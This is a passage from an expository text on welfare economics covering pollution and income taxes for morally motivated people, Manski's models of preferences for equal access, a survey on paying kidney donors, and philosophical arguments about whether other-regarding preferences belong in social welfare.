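$$B'(y) = p + t + k\,mH'$$

The quantity $mH'$ is the harm that one more bag does to all $m$ households together. It is also the harm each household would suffer if every household burned one more bag, which is why the moral household takes a share $k$ of it into account. The efficient amount of coal satisfies $B'(y) = p + mH'$, so the best tax is

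$$t = (1-k)\,mH'$$

If another bag does £10 of damage and $k$ is 0.4, the household already acts as if each bag cost it an extra £4, so the best tax is £6 per bag instead of £10.

To see the effect of setting the tax too high, suppose coal costs £5 a bag, and a household values its first bag at £25 and each further bag at £1 less than the one before. The efficient amount is 10 bags per household.

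| | No tax | Tax of £6 | Tax of £10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish household ($k = 0$) | 20 bags | 14 bags | 10 bags |
| Partly moral household ($k = 0.4$) | 16 bags | 10 bags | 6 bags |
| Household that fully follows the rule ($k = 1$) | 10 bags | 4 bags | 0 bags |

Under the standard £10 tax, the partly moral household goes without four bags that it values at more than their price plus the damage they do.

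Now suppose half the households are selfish and the other half are moral, with a $k$ of 0.8. The efficient taxes are £10 for the selfish and £2 for the moral, but everyone would then claim to be moral. A single tax of £6 leads the selfish to burn 14 bags and the moral to burn 6. Total pollution is right, but the moral households burn too little and the selfish ones too much. Eichner and Pethig show that, with damage and demand of this simple kind, the best single tax depends only on the average $k$. The loss from using a single tax grows with the variance of $k$.

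As with charity, whether this is a loss depends on what counts as welfare. The calculation so far counts only material payoffs. If the planner also counts the moral part of each household's utility, the uneven use of coal is optimal, and £6 is the ideal tax rather than a compromise. Eichner and Pethig set out the case for each measure but focus more on the material one.

The two groups are also likely to disagree about the tax. At £6 a bag, a selfish household pays £84 and a moral one pays £36. If the government shares the revenue equally, each gets £60 back, so the tax moves £24 from each selfish household to each moral one. In *Morals and the Political Economy of Corrective Taxes*, Bierbrauer, Polborn and colleagues examine how a democracy sets carbon taxes when only some voters feel socially responsible for their emissions. They find that welfare falls further if arguments about moral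 obligations polarise the public.

### When a tax changes the motive

A household with a $k$ of 0.4 still subtracts £4 for the harm it does even when a tax charges it for that harm. Some people might instead feel that paying the tax makes up for the harm. For example, a woman might think that 10 bags is the right amount and feel guilty only when she burns more. At a tax of £10 she would burn 10 bags for purely selfish reasons, so her conscience would not reduce her use further, and the standard tax would be right for her.

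Martin Daube and David Ulph reached a similar conclusion in 2016 with a slightly different account of moral behaviour. In their model, the full £10 is the right tax for everyone if people differ only in how moral they are. Eichner and Pethig reply that this does not hold if people also differ in other ways, such as how much they need the coal. The disagreement matters because the two models can fit the same behaviour before a tax and still imply different tax rates.

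A tax or payment might also weaken the moral motive. In 2000 Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in which some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. In a Swiss survey that Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published in 1997, about half of the respondents said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. When the researchers offered compensation, only about a quarter said they would.

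Suppose the coal tax has this effect and lowers $k$ from 0.4 to 0.1. A tax of £2 would then make the household burn 17 bags, one more than with no tax at all. A tax of £9 would reduce consumption to the efficient 10 bags. So a government that expects a tax to weaken people's sense of duty has reason to avoid a small tax, but not necessarily a large one.

Neither study shows that carbon taxes have this effect. Parents may have inferred from the size of the fine that lateness was less serious than they had thought, and the offer of compensation may have made the Swiss site seem more dangerous. In both cases, people could have changed their minds about the facts rather than their duties.

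### Taxes that pay for something people value

Moral motives lower the best tax on pollution, but they can raise the best tax on income. In Muñoz Sobrado (2022), *Taxing Moral Agents*, taxes pay for a public good, such as hospitals, and people ask how much of it there would be if others paid what they pay. If spending per person is $G$ and someone pays $T$ in tax, that person acts as if spending were

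$$(1-k)\,G + k\,T$$

Someone who earns more also pays more tax, so a moral person sees extra work as partly a contribution to hospitals. A tax therefore discourages that person less than it would a self-centred one.

Suppose that without taxes everyone would earn £40,000, and that a selfish person earns £400 less for each percentage point of tax. Every pound per person that the government spends on hospitals is worth £1.50 to each person. If everyone is selfish, the best tax rate is 25 per cent. If everyone has a $k$ of 0.2, each pound of tax they pay feels as if it returns 30p to them, so each percentage point of tax reduces their earnings by only £280. The best rate is then about 42 per cent, even though the planner counts only material payoffs.

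This result holds for identical people and a flat tax. When abilities differ, a high tax on low earners can weaken high earners' moral motive to work. Suppose high earners pay £20,000 in tax and low earners pay £5,000. A surgeon considers cutting her hours until she earns only as much as a low earner. She asks what would happen if all high earners did the same, and concludes that the government would lose £15,000 from each of them. If the government raises the tax on low earners to £12,000, that loss falls to £8,000, so she has a weaker moral motive to keep up her hours.

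Muñoz Sobrado's conclusions come from theory, and the evidence for the motive is indirect. About 60 per cent of people in the World Values Survey say that cheating on taxes is never justifiable. In a later paper, Muñoz-Sobrado (2025) argues that people who ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do may pay their taxes even when enforcement is weak. But people may also pay because they want to obey the law. They would then have no reason to work longer hours for the sake of the hospitals.

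### An option that only some people can have

Suppose a health service can offer video appointments to some of its patients. Everyone keeps the right to see a doctor in person, so the offer can't make anyone who receives it worse off. If people care only about their own appointments, the service should offer video to as many patients as it can.

Manski considers what the service should do if people also care about who has the option. It chooses patients at random, and $s$ is the share who get the offer. Each person's utility includes the term

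$$\alpha s - \beta s(1-s)$$

where $\alpha$ is a taste for breadth, meaning that people like more patients to have the option, and $\beta$ is a taste for equality. The product $s(1-s)$ is zero when nobody or everybody has the option, and largest when half do. If the mean private gain from the offer is $v$, offering it to a share $s$ changes average welfare by

$$\Delta W = (v + \alpha - \beta)\,s + \beta s^2$$

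If the mean private gain is 0.2, the taste for breadth is 0.1 and the taste for equality is 1, the change is $-0.7s + s^2$.

| Share offered the option | Change in welfare | Change if people care only about their own appointments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 35% | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| 60% | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Welfare first falls and then rises as the share of patients offered video grows, so the service should offer video either to nobody or to as many patients as it has room for. The best policy switches when capacity reaches 70 per cent. With room for 60 per cent of patients, the service should offer video to nobody, and with room for 80 per cent, it should offer video to all 80 per cent. A small increase in capacity from 69 to 71 per cent would therefore change the best share from zero to 71 per cent.

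It may seem perverse to refuse 60 per cent of patients an option that would harm nobody's own care. In the model, this result follows from a very strong taste for equality. With a $\beta$ of 0.3 or less, the service should always offer as much as it can. The model also covers only one period. If the service had to start with 60 per cent this year to reach everyone next year, a temporary loss of 0.06 could be worth a later gain of 0.30.

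The answer also depends on what people mean by equality. A random draw gives every patient the same chance, so people who only want equal chances would not object to a 60 per cent offer. Others might care about equality between groups. Suppose half the patients live in villages, where the mean private gain is 0.3, and half live in towns, where it is 0.1. In Manski's second model, inequality between the groups reduces welfare by $\delta(s_1 - s_0)^2$, where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the shares of villagers and townspeople who get the offer.

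If the service has room for 60 per cent of all patients and there is no taste for equality, it should offer video to every villager and 20 per cent of townspeople. If the taste for equality, $\delta$, is 0.125 and the taste for breadth is again 0.1, the shares should be 70 per cent of villagers and 50 per cent of townspeople. Both shares approach 60 per cent as $\delta$ rises, but the service never has a reason to withdraw the offer, because it can treat the groups equally at any level of supply.

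Economists could instead put the dislike of unequal opportunity into the planner's rule. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) does this for incomes. Its planner calculates the expected utility of people from each kind of background and gives extra weight to the backgrounds with the worst prospects. Such a planner could act against unequal opportunities even if nobody minded them. But as long as its measure of welfare rises whenever one group's prospects improve and no other group's worsen, it would never withhold such an improvement. Manski's planner might, because it counts other people's dislike of the inequality as a loss.

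The tastes in these examples are invented, and Manski acknowledges that nobody has measured the real ones. Until someone does, he suggests that economists calculate the best policy for a range of possible preferences. For video appointments, the taste for equality would matter only if it exceeded the private gain and the taste for breadth combined.

### Paying for kidneys

Under the usual assumptions, a sale is a Pareto improvement if both people agree to it and it affects nobody else. Yet governments ban some sales because other people object to them. The economist Alvin Roth calls these "repugnant transactions". One example is paying kidney donors, which is illegal in every country except Iran, although about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2018.

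Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, asked 2,666 Americans whether they would accept payments if these led to more transplants. Each respondent considered one of eight systems, which differed in whether donors received $30,000 or $100,000, whether this came as cash or as benefits such as tax credits, and whether the patient or a public agency paid. The respondent then chose between this system and the current one at five levels of supply. The lowest was the current level, about half of annual demand for kidneys, and the highest met all of it.

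The researchers assumed that a person's support depends on

$$U = \Pi + \rho Q$$

where $\Pi$ is how much the person likes or dislikes the system itself, $Q$ is the increase in supply, in percentage points of annual demand, and $\rho$ is the value of each point. If $\Pi$ is −2 and $\rho$ is 0.1, the person accepts payments once supply rises by more than 20 points. If $\Pi$ is −10, even the full 50 points would not be enough.

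| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| In favour of payments at every level of supply | 46% |
| Opposed at every level | 21% |
| Opposed at first, but in favour once supply rose enough | 18% |
| In favour at first, but opposed at higher levels | 4.5% |
| No clear pattern | 11% |

Of the 18 per cent who came to support payments, almost 40 per cent (about 7 per cent of the whole sample) did so at the first increase, a modest 14 points. Another 15 per cent (fewer than 3 per cent of the whole sample) did so only when payments would meet all demand and end the shortage.

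Some of the 21 per cent who always objected may have been worried about an outcome rather than payment itself. The survey specified the number of transplants but not what would happen to donors, so respondents could have objected because they expected payments to exploit poor people. Supporters were not necessarily thinking about supply either, because 46 per cent favoured payments even if they produced no extra kidneys. Some of them may have thought it unfair that donors get nothing.

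Support depended heavily on who paid. With no increase in supply, 64 per cent supported payments by a public agency and 49 per cent supported payments by patients. When payments met all demand, support rose to 77 and 63 per cent respectively. Payments by patients would therefore have to end the shortage to be about as popular as agency payments that didn't increase supply at all. The main objection to making patients pay was that it would be unfair to them, presumably because the poor could not afford a kidney. The size of the payment and whether it was in cash made little difference to support.

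These answers were about a hypothetical law, and Chen and Schonger's experiment suggests that people may give more weight to duty when their choices probably won't take effect. To test whether people would give up money for their views, Elias and colleagues offered respondents an extra dollar for letting the researchers give another dollar to a foundation that favours wider compensation for donors. Only 21 per cent of those who always opposed payments agreed, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference suggests that the objections were sincere. But most of the others also refused, so a refusal doesn't prove a moral objection.

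Elias and colleagues recommend pilot studies of payments, since some people's support depends on how many more transplants they would produce. A pilot would not settle how much the remaining objections should weigh against the benefits. They cite an estimate that each transplant is worth over $1 million, including the value of a longer and healthier life. Meeting all demand would mean about 19,000 more transplants a year, worth at least $19 billion. If 21 per cent of America's roughly 250 million adults object whatever the benefits, the ban on payments would have to be worth about $360 a year to each of them to justify the lost transplants, compared with the one dollar the experiment asked them to give up. This calculation leaves out the risks to donors and everyone else's views.

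## Whether other-regarding and moral preferences should count in social welfare

About a fifth of the Americans in Elias and colleagues' survey opposed paying kidney donors even if payments would end the shortage. A planner who adds up everyone's preferences has to give those objections some weight. Many economists and philosophers would give them none, because they think some preferences about other people's lives should not affect policy, however sincerely held. They have several reasons, each of which excludes a different set of preferences.

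### Who happens to be liked

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients. The medicine is worth 12 to Martin, who has no friends. It is worth 10 to Grace, whose five friends would each gain 1 from her recovery. If the planner counts only what the patients gain, Martin gets the dose, by 12 to 10. If the planner also counts the friends, Grace gets it, by 15 to 12.

Martin gains more from the medicine, and his loneliness seems a poor reason to refuse it to him. As Fleurbaey explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists usually ignore altruism and jealousy to avoid results like this.

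The relief Grace's friends feel is real, and a planner who leaves it out treats five people as if they didn't care. Other people's tastes also affect everyone's prospects in ordinary markets. If the public loves music, people born with musical talent do well, and few economists would ignore the public's love of music for that reason. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that music lovers only want music and help musicians incidentally, whereas Grace's friends want Grace in particular to recover. That difference is real, but a singer whom nobody wants to hear still does badly because of other people's tastes.

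The argument has much less force against impartial concern. Suppose Grace's friends are replaced by five strangers who would each gain 1 from either patient's recovery. The totals are then 17 for Martin and 15 for Grace, so Martin still gets the dose. Someone who wants less poverty, whoever the poor are, is more like these strangers than like Grace's friends. Keeping popularity out of policy is therefore a reason to ignore friendships and feuds, but not a general dislike of inequality.

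### Double counting

In 1977 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. In his example, a white applicant may like a law school's policy of excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian should count only personal preferences. Counting external preferences too, he said, is a form of double counting that makes people's chances of getting what they want depend partly on whether others respect them or approve of how they live.

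The planner in the hospital case does not seem to count anything twice, since Grace's utility enters the sum once and so does each friend's. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a planner who ignored external preferences would undercount the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" assumes what Dworkin needed to prove. Dworkin later explained that he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

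His better argument concerns preferences that conflict with utilitarianism. A Nazi wants the preferences of Jews to count for less. Utilitarians add up preferences because they think everyone's preferences matter equally, so a utilitarian who helps satisfy the Nazi's preference undermines the reason for counting it. Chang does not think this is a logical contradiction, since a planner can believe a political theory is false and still count its followers' disappointment. But if the planner did count it, the best policy would depend on how many people believed the false theory.

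Dworkin's reasoning applies to Nazism and to every other political theory that competes with utilitarianism, including Rawls's, so the planner would also have to ignore a citizen's wish for a fairer society. Dworkin would even exclude an ascetic's preference for consuming less so that others can have more. Chang points out that a planner who followed Dworkin would give no weight to the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to discourage them from doing it. Chang would therefore count moral preferences about a person's own life and exclude only those about other people's. Under his rule, Joan's reluctance to lie to the customer about the sofa would count, but a passer-by's objection to the lie would not.

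### Malice and envy

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they dislike even knowing that a small minority lives among them. Suppose 50 million people would each gain 0.01 units of utility from expelling the minority, and each person expelled would lose 1,000. The majority's gains add up to 500,000, so a utilitarian planner would expel any minority of fewer than 500 people. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that no actual Nazis had desires intense enough to justify what they did, and that people's moral intuitions are not designed for fantastic cases. But this example doesn't require intense desires, because even a mild dislike is enough if the majority is sufficiently large.

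John Harsanyi, another utilitarian, proposed leaving antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, out of social welfare. He thought that utilitarian ethics rests on general goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else. Malicious people would still belong to the moral community, but their hostile preferences wouldn't count.

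A standard of goodwill for deciding which preferences count has to come from a moral theory, because the preferences themselves don't supply it. A mother's joy at her daughter's success and a neighbour's envy of it are equally real, and both depend on someone else's life. A planner who counts the joy and ignores the envy has judged that only the joy deserves support. Harsanyi at first kept altruistic preferences, although he recognised that most people care more about their family and friends than about strangers. In 1988 he accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences. This avoids the need to separate good feelings from bad ones, but it excludes sympathy along with envy.

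A planner might reasonably adopt a moral theory that condemns malice, but would still have to recognise malice in practice. A woman who rejects £2 out of £10 in an ultimatum game may be envious or standing up for fairness. A man who wants higher taxes on the rich may resent them or think they don't deserve their incomes. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, which is also a common response to injustice. The weights economists estimate from money games mix these motives, so a planner could not simply remove the envy and keep the concern for fairness.

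The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell would count even malicious preferences. They expect that a sadist's gain will normally be smaller than the harm to others, and that policies which frustrate such preferences may eventually change them. Chang finds it implausible that the case against genocide should depend on whether people's hatred can change. Sen gave an example that doesn't depend on the size of the gains. In one situation, a government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich one for pleasure. If each man has the same utility in both situations, a planner who looks only at utilities cannot prefer the tax.

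### Preferences that do not benefit the person

Another argument for excluding these preferences is that people may want things that do them no good. In 1977 Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture abroad makes Helen miserable, she gains when it stops, and Sen would call her concern sympathy. He would call it commitment if torture doesn't upset her but she gives up her weekends to campaign against it because she thinks it is wrong.

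The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a general version of this view in a 2012 book. He treats preferences as overall rankings that reflect everything a person considers relevant, including moral principles. People can therefore prefer something that does not benefit them, and satisfying a preference does not in itself make anyone better off. Hausman thinks preferences are good evidence of welfare only when people are well informed and judging what is good for themselves.

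Suppose a new tax costs Helen £500, but she would pay £600 to see it introduced, purely on principle. A planner who counts all her preferences records a gain of £100. Hausman could say that she is £500 worse off and has made a sacrifice for something she believes in. Manski could accept that description, because his utility represents whatever people want. But a rise in his $W$ would then mean that people had got more of what they wanted, though their lives might not have gone any better.

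A planner who counted only benefits to the person would face a problem with malice, because a man who enjoys his rival's ruin really does benefit from it. The different reasons for exclusion therefore lead to different rules:

| Preference | Dworkin's rule | Harsanyi's original rule | Only benefits to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother's joy at her daughter's success | Excluded | Counted | Counted |
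| A man's pleasure at his rival's ruin | Excluded | Excluded | Counted |
| A voter's principled wish for the rich to help the poor, at the voter's own expense | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Harsanyi's original rule excludes the voter's wish because he distinguished moral preferences from personal ones and calculated social utility from personal ones only. Many people would probably want to exclude the pleasure at the rival's ruin and count the other two preferences, but none of these rules does that.

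### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about other people's private lives can also conflict with basic liberties. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example about a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude doesn't want to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but would rather have the prude read it because he would enjoy the prude's discomfort.

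| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | Prude reads it | Lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. The lewd man wants to read it, so it is better that he reads it than that nobody does. The prude doesn't want to read it, so it is better that nobody reads it than that he does. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle it is better that the prude reads it. Each of the three states is then worse than another, and the planner can't choose a best one. Sen concluded that even very limited rights can conflict with the Pareto principle.

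If the planner ignores what each man wants the other to read, the conflict disappears: the lewd man reads the book and the prude does not. This seems to support Dworkin's rule, but both men would prefer another outcome that was available.

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested that people should be able to trade their rights. The prude could agree to read the book if the lewd man agreed not to. Sen replied that the prude's promise would be hard to enforce, and that people who value liberty might refuse the deal. Chang answers that being hard to enforce doesn't make the deal a bad one. And if the lewd man refuses because he believes in the freedom to read, then all things considered he prefers to leave matters as they are. The two men would no longer agree that the prude should read the book, so the Pareto principle would not support it.

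Other economists have argued that a right is a permission to choose and doesn't determine which outcome is best. Suppose Asha wants to wear the same colour of shirt as Ben, but Ben wants to wear a different colour from Asha. Whatever they wear, one of them would rather change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura with pointing out in 1992 that both people's rights are respected because each chose their own shirt.

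On this view, a government can protect private choices by law without excluding any preferences from $W$. This makes Sen's paradox a weaker argument for exclusion. But a planner who counted everybody's disapproval might grant fewer rights.

### The case for counting every preference

Manski objects that philosophers have for thousands of years claimed the authority to interpret the general welfare, whether or not other people agree. A planner who excludes some preferences from social welfare claims a similar authority. In 1990 the philosopher Jonathan Riley contrasted "ethical" conceptions of utility with "crudely subjective" ones, and suggested that researchers could restrict themselves to morally acceptable preferences. Manski wants economists to study the preferences people actually have, including their views about justice, so that economists don't recommend what they themselves value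 and call it the general welfare.

Fehr and Charness make a similar point about economics, which they suggest is built on "a deep commitment to respect individuals' preferences". If many people are altruistic, averse to inequality or concerned about equality of opportunity, they argue, it makes little sense to calculate the best policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. An economist who claims to respect preferences needs a reason for leaving out something that most people care about. Convenience is not a good enough reason, although a moral objection to malice might be. Leaving out such preferences would also count willing taxpayers as losers, like the rich people in the earlier example who all wanted a tax to help the poor.

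Kaplow and Shavell have a more formal argument for basing policy on utilities alone. In 2001 they published a proof under the title *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. The core of the argument is short. In the earlier example of the man jailed without trial, call the state with the jailing $x'$ and the state without it $x$. Everyone's utility is the same in both, but the planner prefers $x$. Now let $x''$ be the same as $x'$ except that everyone has slightly more money. If the extra amount is small enough, the planner still prefers $x$. But for every person $j$,

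$$u_j(x'') > u_j(x') = u_j(x)$$

so everyone prefers $x''$ to the state that the planner chooses. For example, if the planner values the trial at 10 points and an extra pound for everyone at 2 points, the planner will refuse to give up the trial for £4 each, although the whole population would accept.

The proof requires some good, such as money, that everyone wants more of. It also requires the planner's ranking to change without sudden jumps as people get more of this good.

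### What the proof leaves open

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem is an argument against a planner adding a separate concern for fairness to those people already have. It gives no reason to ignore people's own tastes for fairness. If citizens dislike the missing trial, Kaplow and Shavell would count that as they would any other taste.

The theorem is also an objection to leaving people's concern for fairness out of social welfare. Suppose every citizen would pay £5 to live in a country that gives everyone a fair trial, although none expects to need one. A planner who excludes this preference will refuse to spend even £1 per person on trials, and so will choose a state that everyone likes less.

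Some kinds of fairness are compatible with the theorem. Lockwood and Weinzierl's planner gives extra weight to people with low wages, but the weighted total still rises if everybody's utility rises. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a planner who is indifferent between two states whenever everyone else is can still favour a person because of a physical handicap. Under the Pareto principle, the planner can therefore decide whose utility should count for more.

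The conflict between fairness and the Pareto principle may never arise in practice. Chang points out that people cannot unanimously prefer the unfair state if even one citizen always prefers the fair one, however much money that citizen would get in the unfair one. A country of millions very probably has at least one such citizen. Kaplow and Shavell reply that accepting the Pareto principle still limits which criteria a person can consistently use. This is logically correct, but a planner who refused to count sadism would violate the principle only when everybody, including the victim, preferred the sadist's outcome, and the planner might reasonably accept such violations.

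Economists have seldom kept to utilities alone. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, argue that leading economists of the twentieth century gave weight to equality, justice and freedom when they dealt with practical problems, whatever theory they officially held. They add that if people cared only about their own incomes, a strict welfare economist could not take into account whether they lived in a democracy or a dictatorship, provided the regime didn't affect anyone's income. This history suggests that few leading economists were willing to apply their theories strictly, though it doesn't prove that they were right to depart from them.

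### Excluding only some preferences

In 1986 the political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed that planners continue to add up preferences but first remove some of them with "input filters", a process he called laundering preferences. He argued that the method itself can justify a filter, because anyone who adds up people's preferences has a reason for doing so, and some preferences are incompatible with that reason. The proposal leaves open which preferences to remove.

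A modest filter would remove only preferences that rest on mistakes. Harsanyi wanted to use the preferences that people would have if they knew the facts and reasoned carefully. Suppose a man objects to a hostel for refugees only because he wrongly believes that it will increase crime. A planner could discount his objection without criticising his values. But this filter would not remove the objection of a man who knows the facts and hates refugees.

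Dworkin thought that democracies need rights partly because votes can't reveal people's motives. If a town votes against allowing a mosque, the result doesn't show how many voters were worried about parking and how many disliked Muslims. A constitution can protect liberties such as free expression in advance, where external preferences are likely to decide the vote. The government then doesn't have to measure anyone's motives, but it must still judge which liberties need protection.

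Chang would exclude external preferences only when people disagree. If everyone prefers one state to another, the planner follows them, whatever their reasons, so the prude and the lewd man can make their deal. If some people would lose, the planner ignores external preferences, so a hostile majority can't expel a minority that wants to stay. Chang can give priority to the Pareto principle and still care about fairness because his ranking can change abruptly when unanimity ends, which Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes can't happen.

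Kaplow and Shavell think it odd that a trivial change should alter the basis of a decision. Suppose a million people would each pay £100 for a memorial to the victims of a foreign famine, purely out of concern for the victims' families, and the government can build it for £50 each. One other citizen has no interest in the memorial. If she gains a penny from it, everybody is in favour and the planner should build it, but if she loses a penny, the planner must ignore the million people's wish for the memorial and count only the £50 each would pay. Chang replies that there is an important moral difference between a policy that benefits everyone and one that sacrifices somebody to satisfy other people's external preferences. The difference is real, but it can hardly justify giving so much weight to a penny. Chang accepts that a planner could relax the unanimity requirement, which would make the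 rule more practical but reopen the question of how much harm to accept.

One can also test people's preferences against their own values. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000), in *Consistency between tastes and values*, imagine a politician called Bob who campaigns for strict laws against illegal immigration while employing an illegal immigrant, Anita, as a babysitter. They ask what would happen if everyone had Bob's tastes and society combined them by a method that Bob accepts. If Bob believes in adopting whatever is in everyone's interests, society would let people like Anita come and work. Bob opposes this in parliament, so his tastes are inconsistent with his values.

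This test avoids imposing a planner's morality on Bob, but it can't determine whether he should dismiss Anita or change his politics. A bigot whose tastes and values agreed would presumably pass it. In the five applications they work through, Gravel and colleagues also assume that people's tastes concern only their own part of the social state, so these applications don't show how the test would apply to altruism or malice.

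### Disagreement about how to combine preferences

A planner who counted every preference would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose three people face three policies. The last column shows the largest shortfall, which is the most anyone loses by not getting their favourite policy.

| Policy | First person | Second person | Third person | Total | Lowest | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
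| A | 14 | 8 | 1 | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

A utilitarian planner chooses A, which has the highest total. A planner who looks only at the worst-off person chooses B. A planner who minimizes the largest shortfall chooses C. Decision theorists call this last rule minimax regret, and Manski thinks it deserves more attention in social planning.

The planner could ask the three people which rule they prefer. If they judge the rules only by their results, the first two will want the highest total and the third will want to protect the worst-off. The planner then needs another rule to combine these answers, and in this example each rule would select itself. Adding up utilities leads back to A, looking at the worst-off to B, and minimising the largest shortfall to C. A majority vote would favour the highest total, but majority voting is also a rule,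 and the third person might not accept it. Even people who set aside their own interests can disagree about whether the worst-off should have priority.

Manski concludes that welfare economics apparently can't rest entirely on people's preferences, because each rule for combining preferences requires another. Harsanyi and Rawls both tried to avoid this regress by asking what people would choose if they didn't know what position in society they would have. Harsanyi argued that they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average utility. In the example, that is A, with an average of about 7.7. Rawls argued that they would protect the worst-off position, which here would favour B if utility stood in for the basic goods that concerned him. Whether someone agrees with Rawls or Harsanyi might then depend on how willing they are to risk ending up as the third person,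 which turns the disagreement about fairness into one about risk.

Manski regards these arguments as ingenious thought experiments and doubts that they reveal a real consensus. He quotes Arrow, who wrote in a 1973 review of Rawls's book that no rule can be "completely acceptable to all".

The choice of rule also determines whether the number of people in each position matters. If a thousand people were in the third person's position instead of one, B would have the highest total instead of A. The other two rules ignore how many people are in each position, so they would still choose B and C respectively. In 2022 Stephen DeCanio, Manski and Alan Sanstad used minimax regret to choose a climate policy when people disagreed about the discount rate, considering rates from 1 to 7 per cent. They didn't have to decide whose rate was right, but their method would give the same answer whether one person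 in a million favoured 7 per cent or nearly everybody did.

Manski does not expect people to agree on a rule. A democracy has no planner outside society, and the political process that makes its decisions need not maximise any social welfare function. Economists can help by working out which policy follows from each rule, so that voters and legislators can see what they would be choosing.
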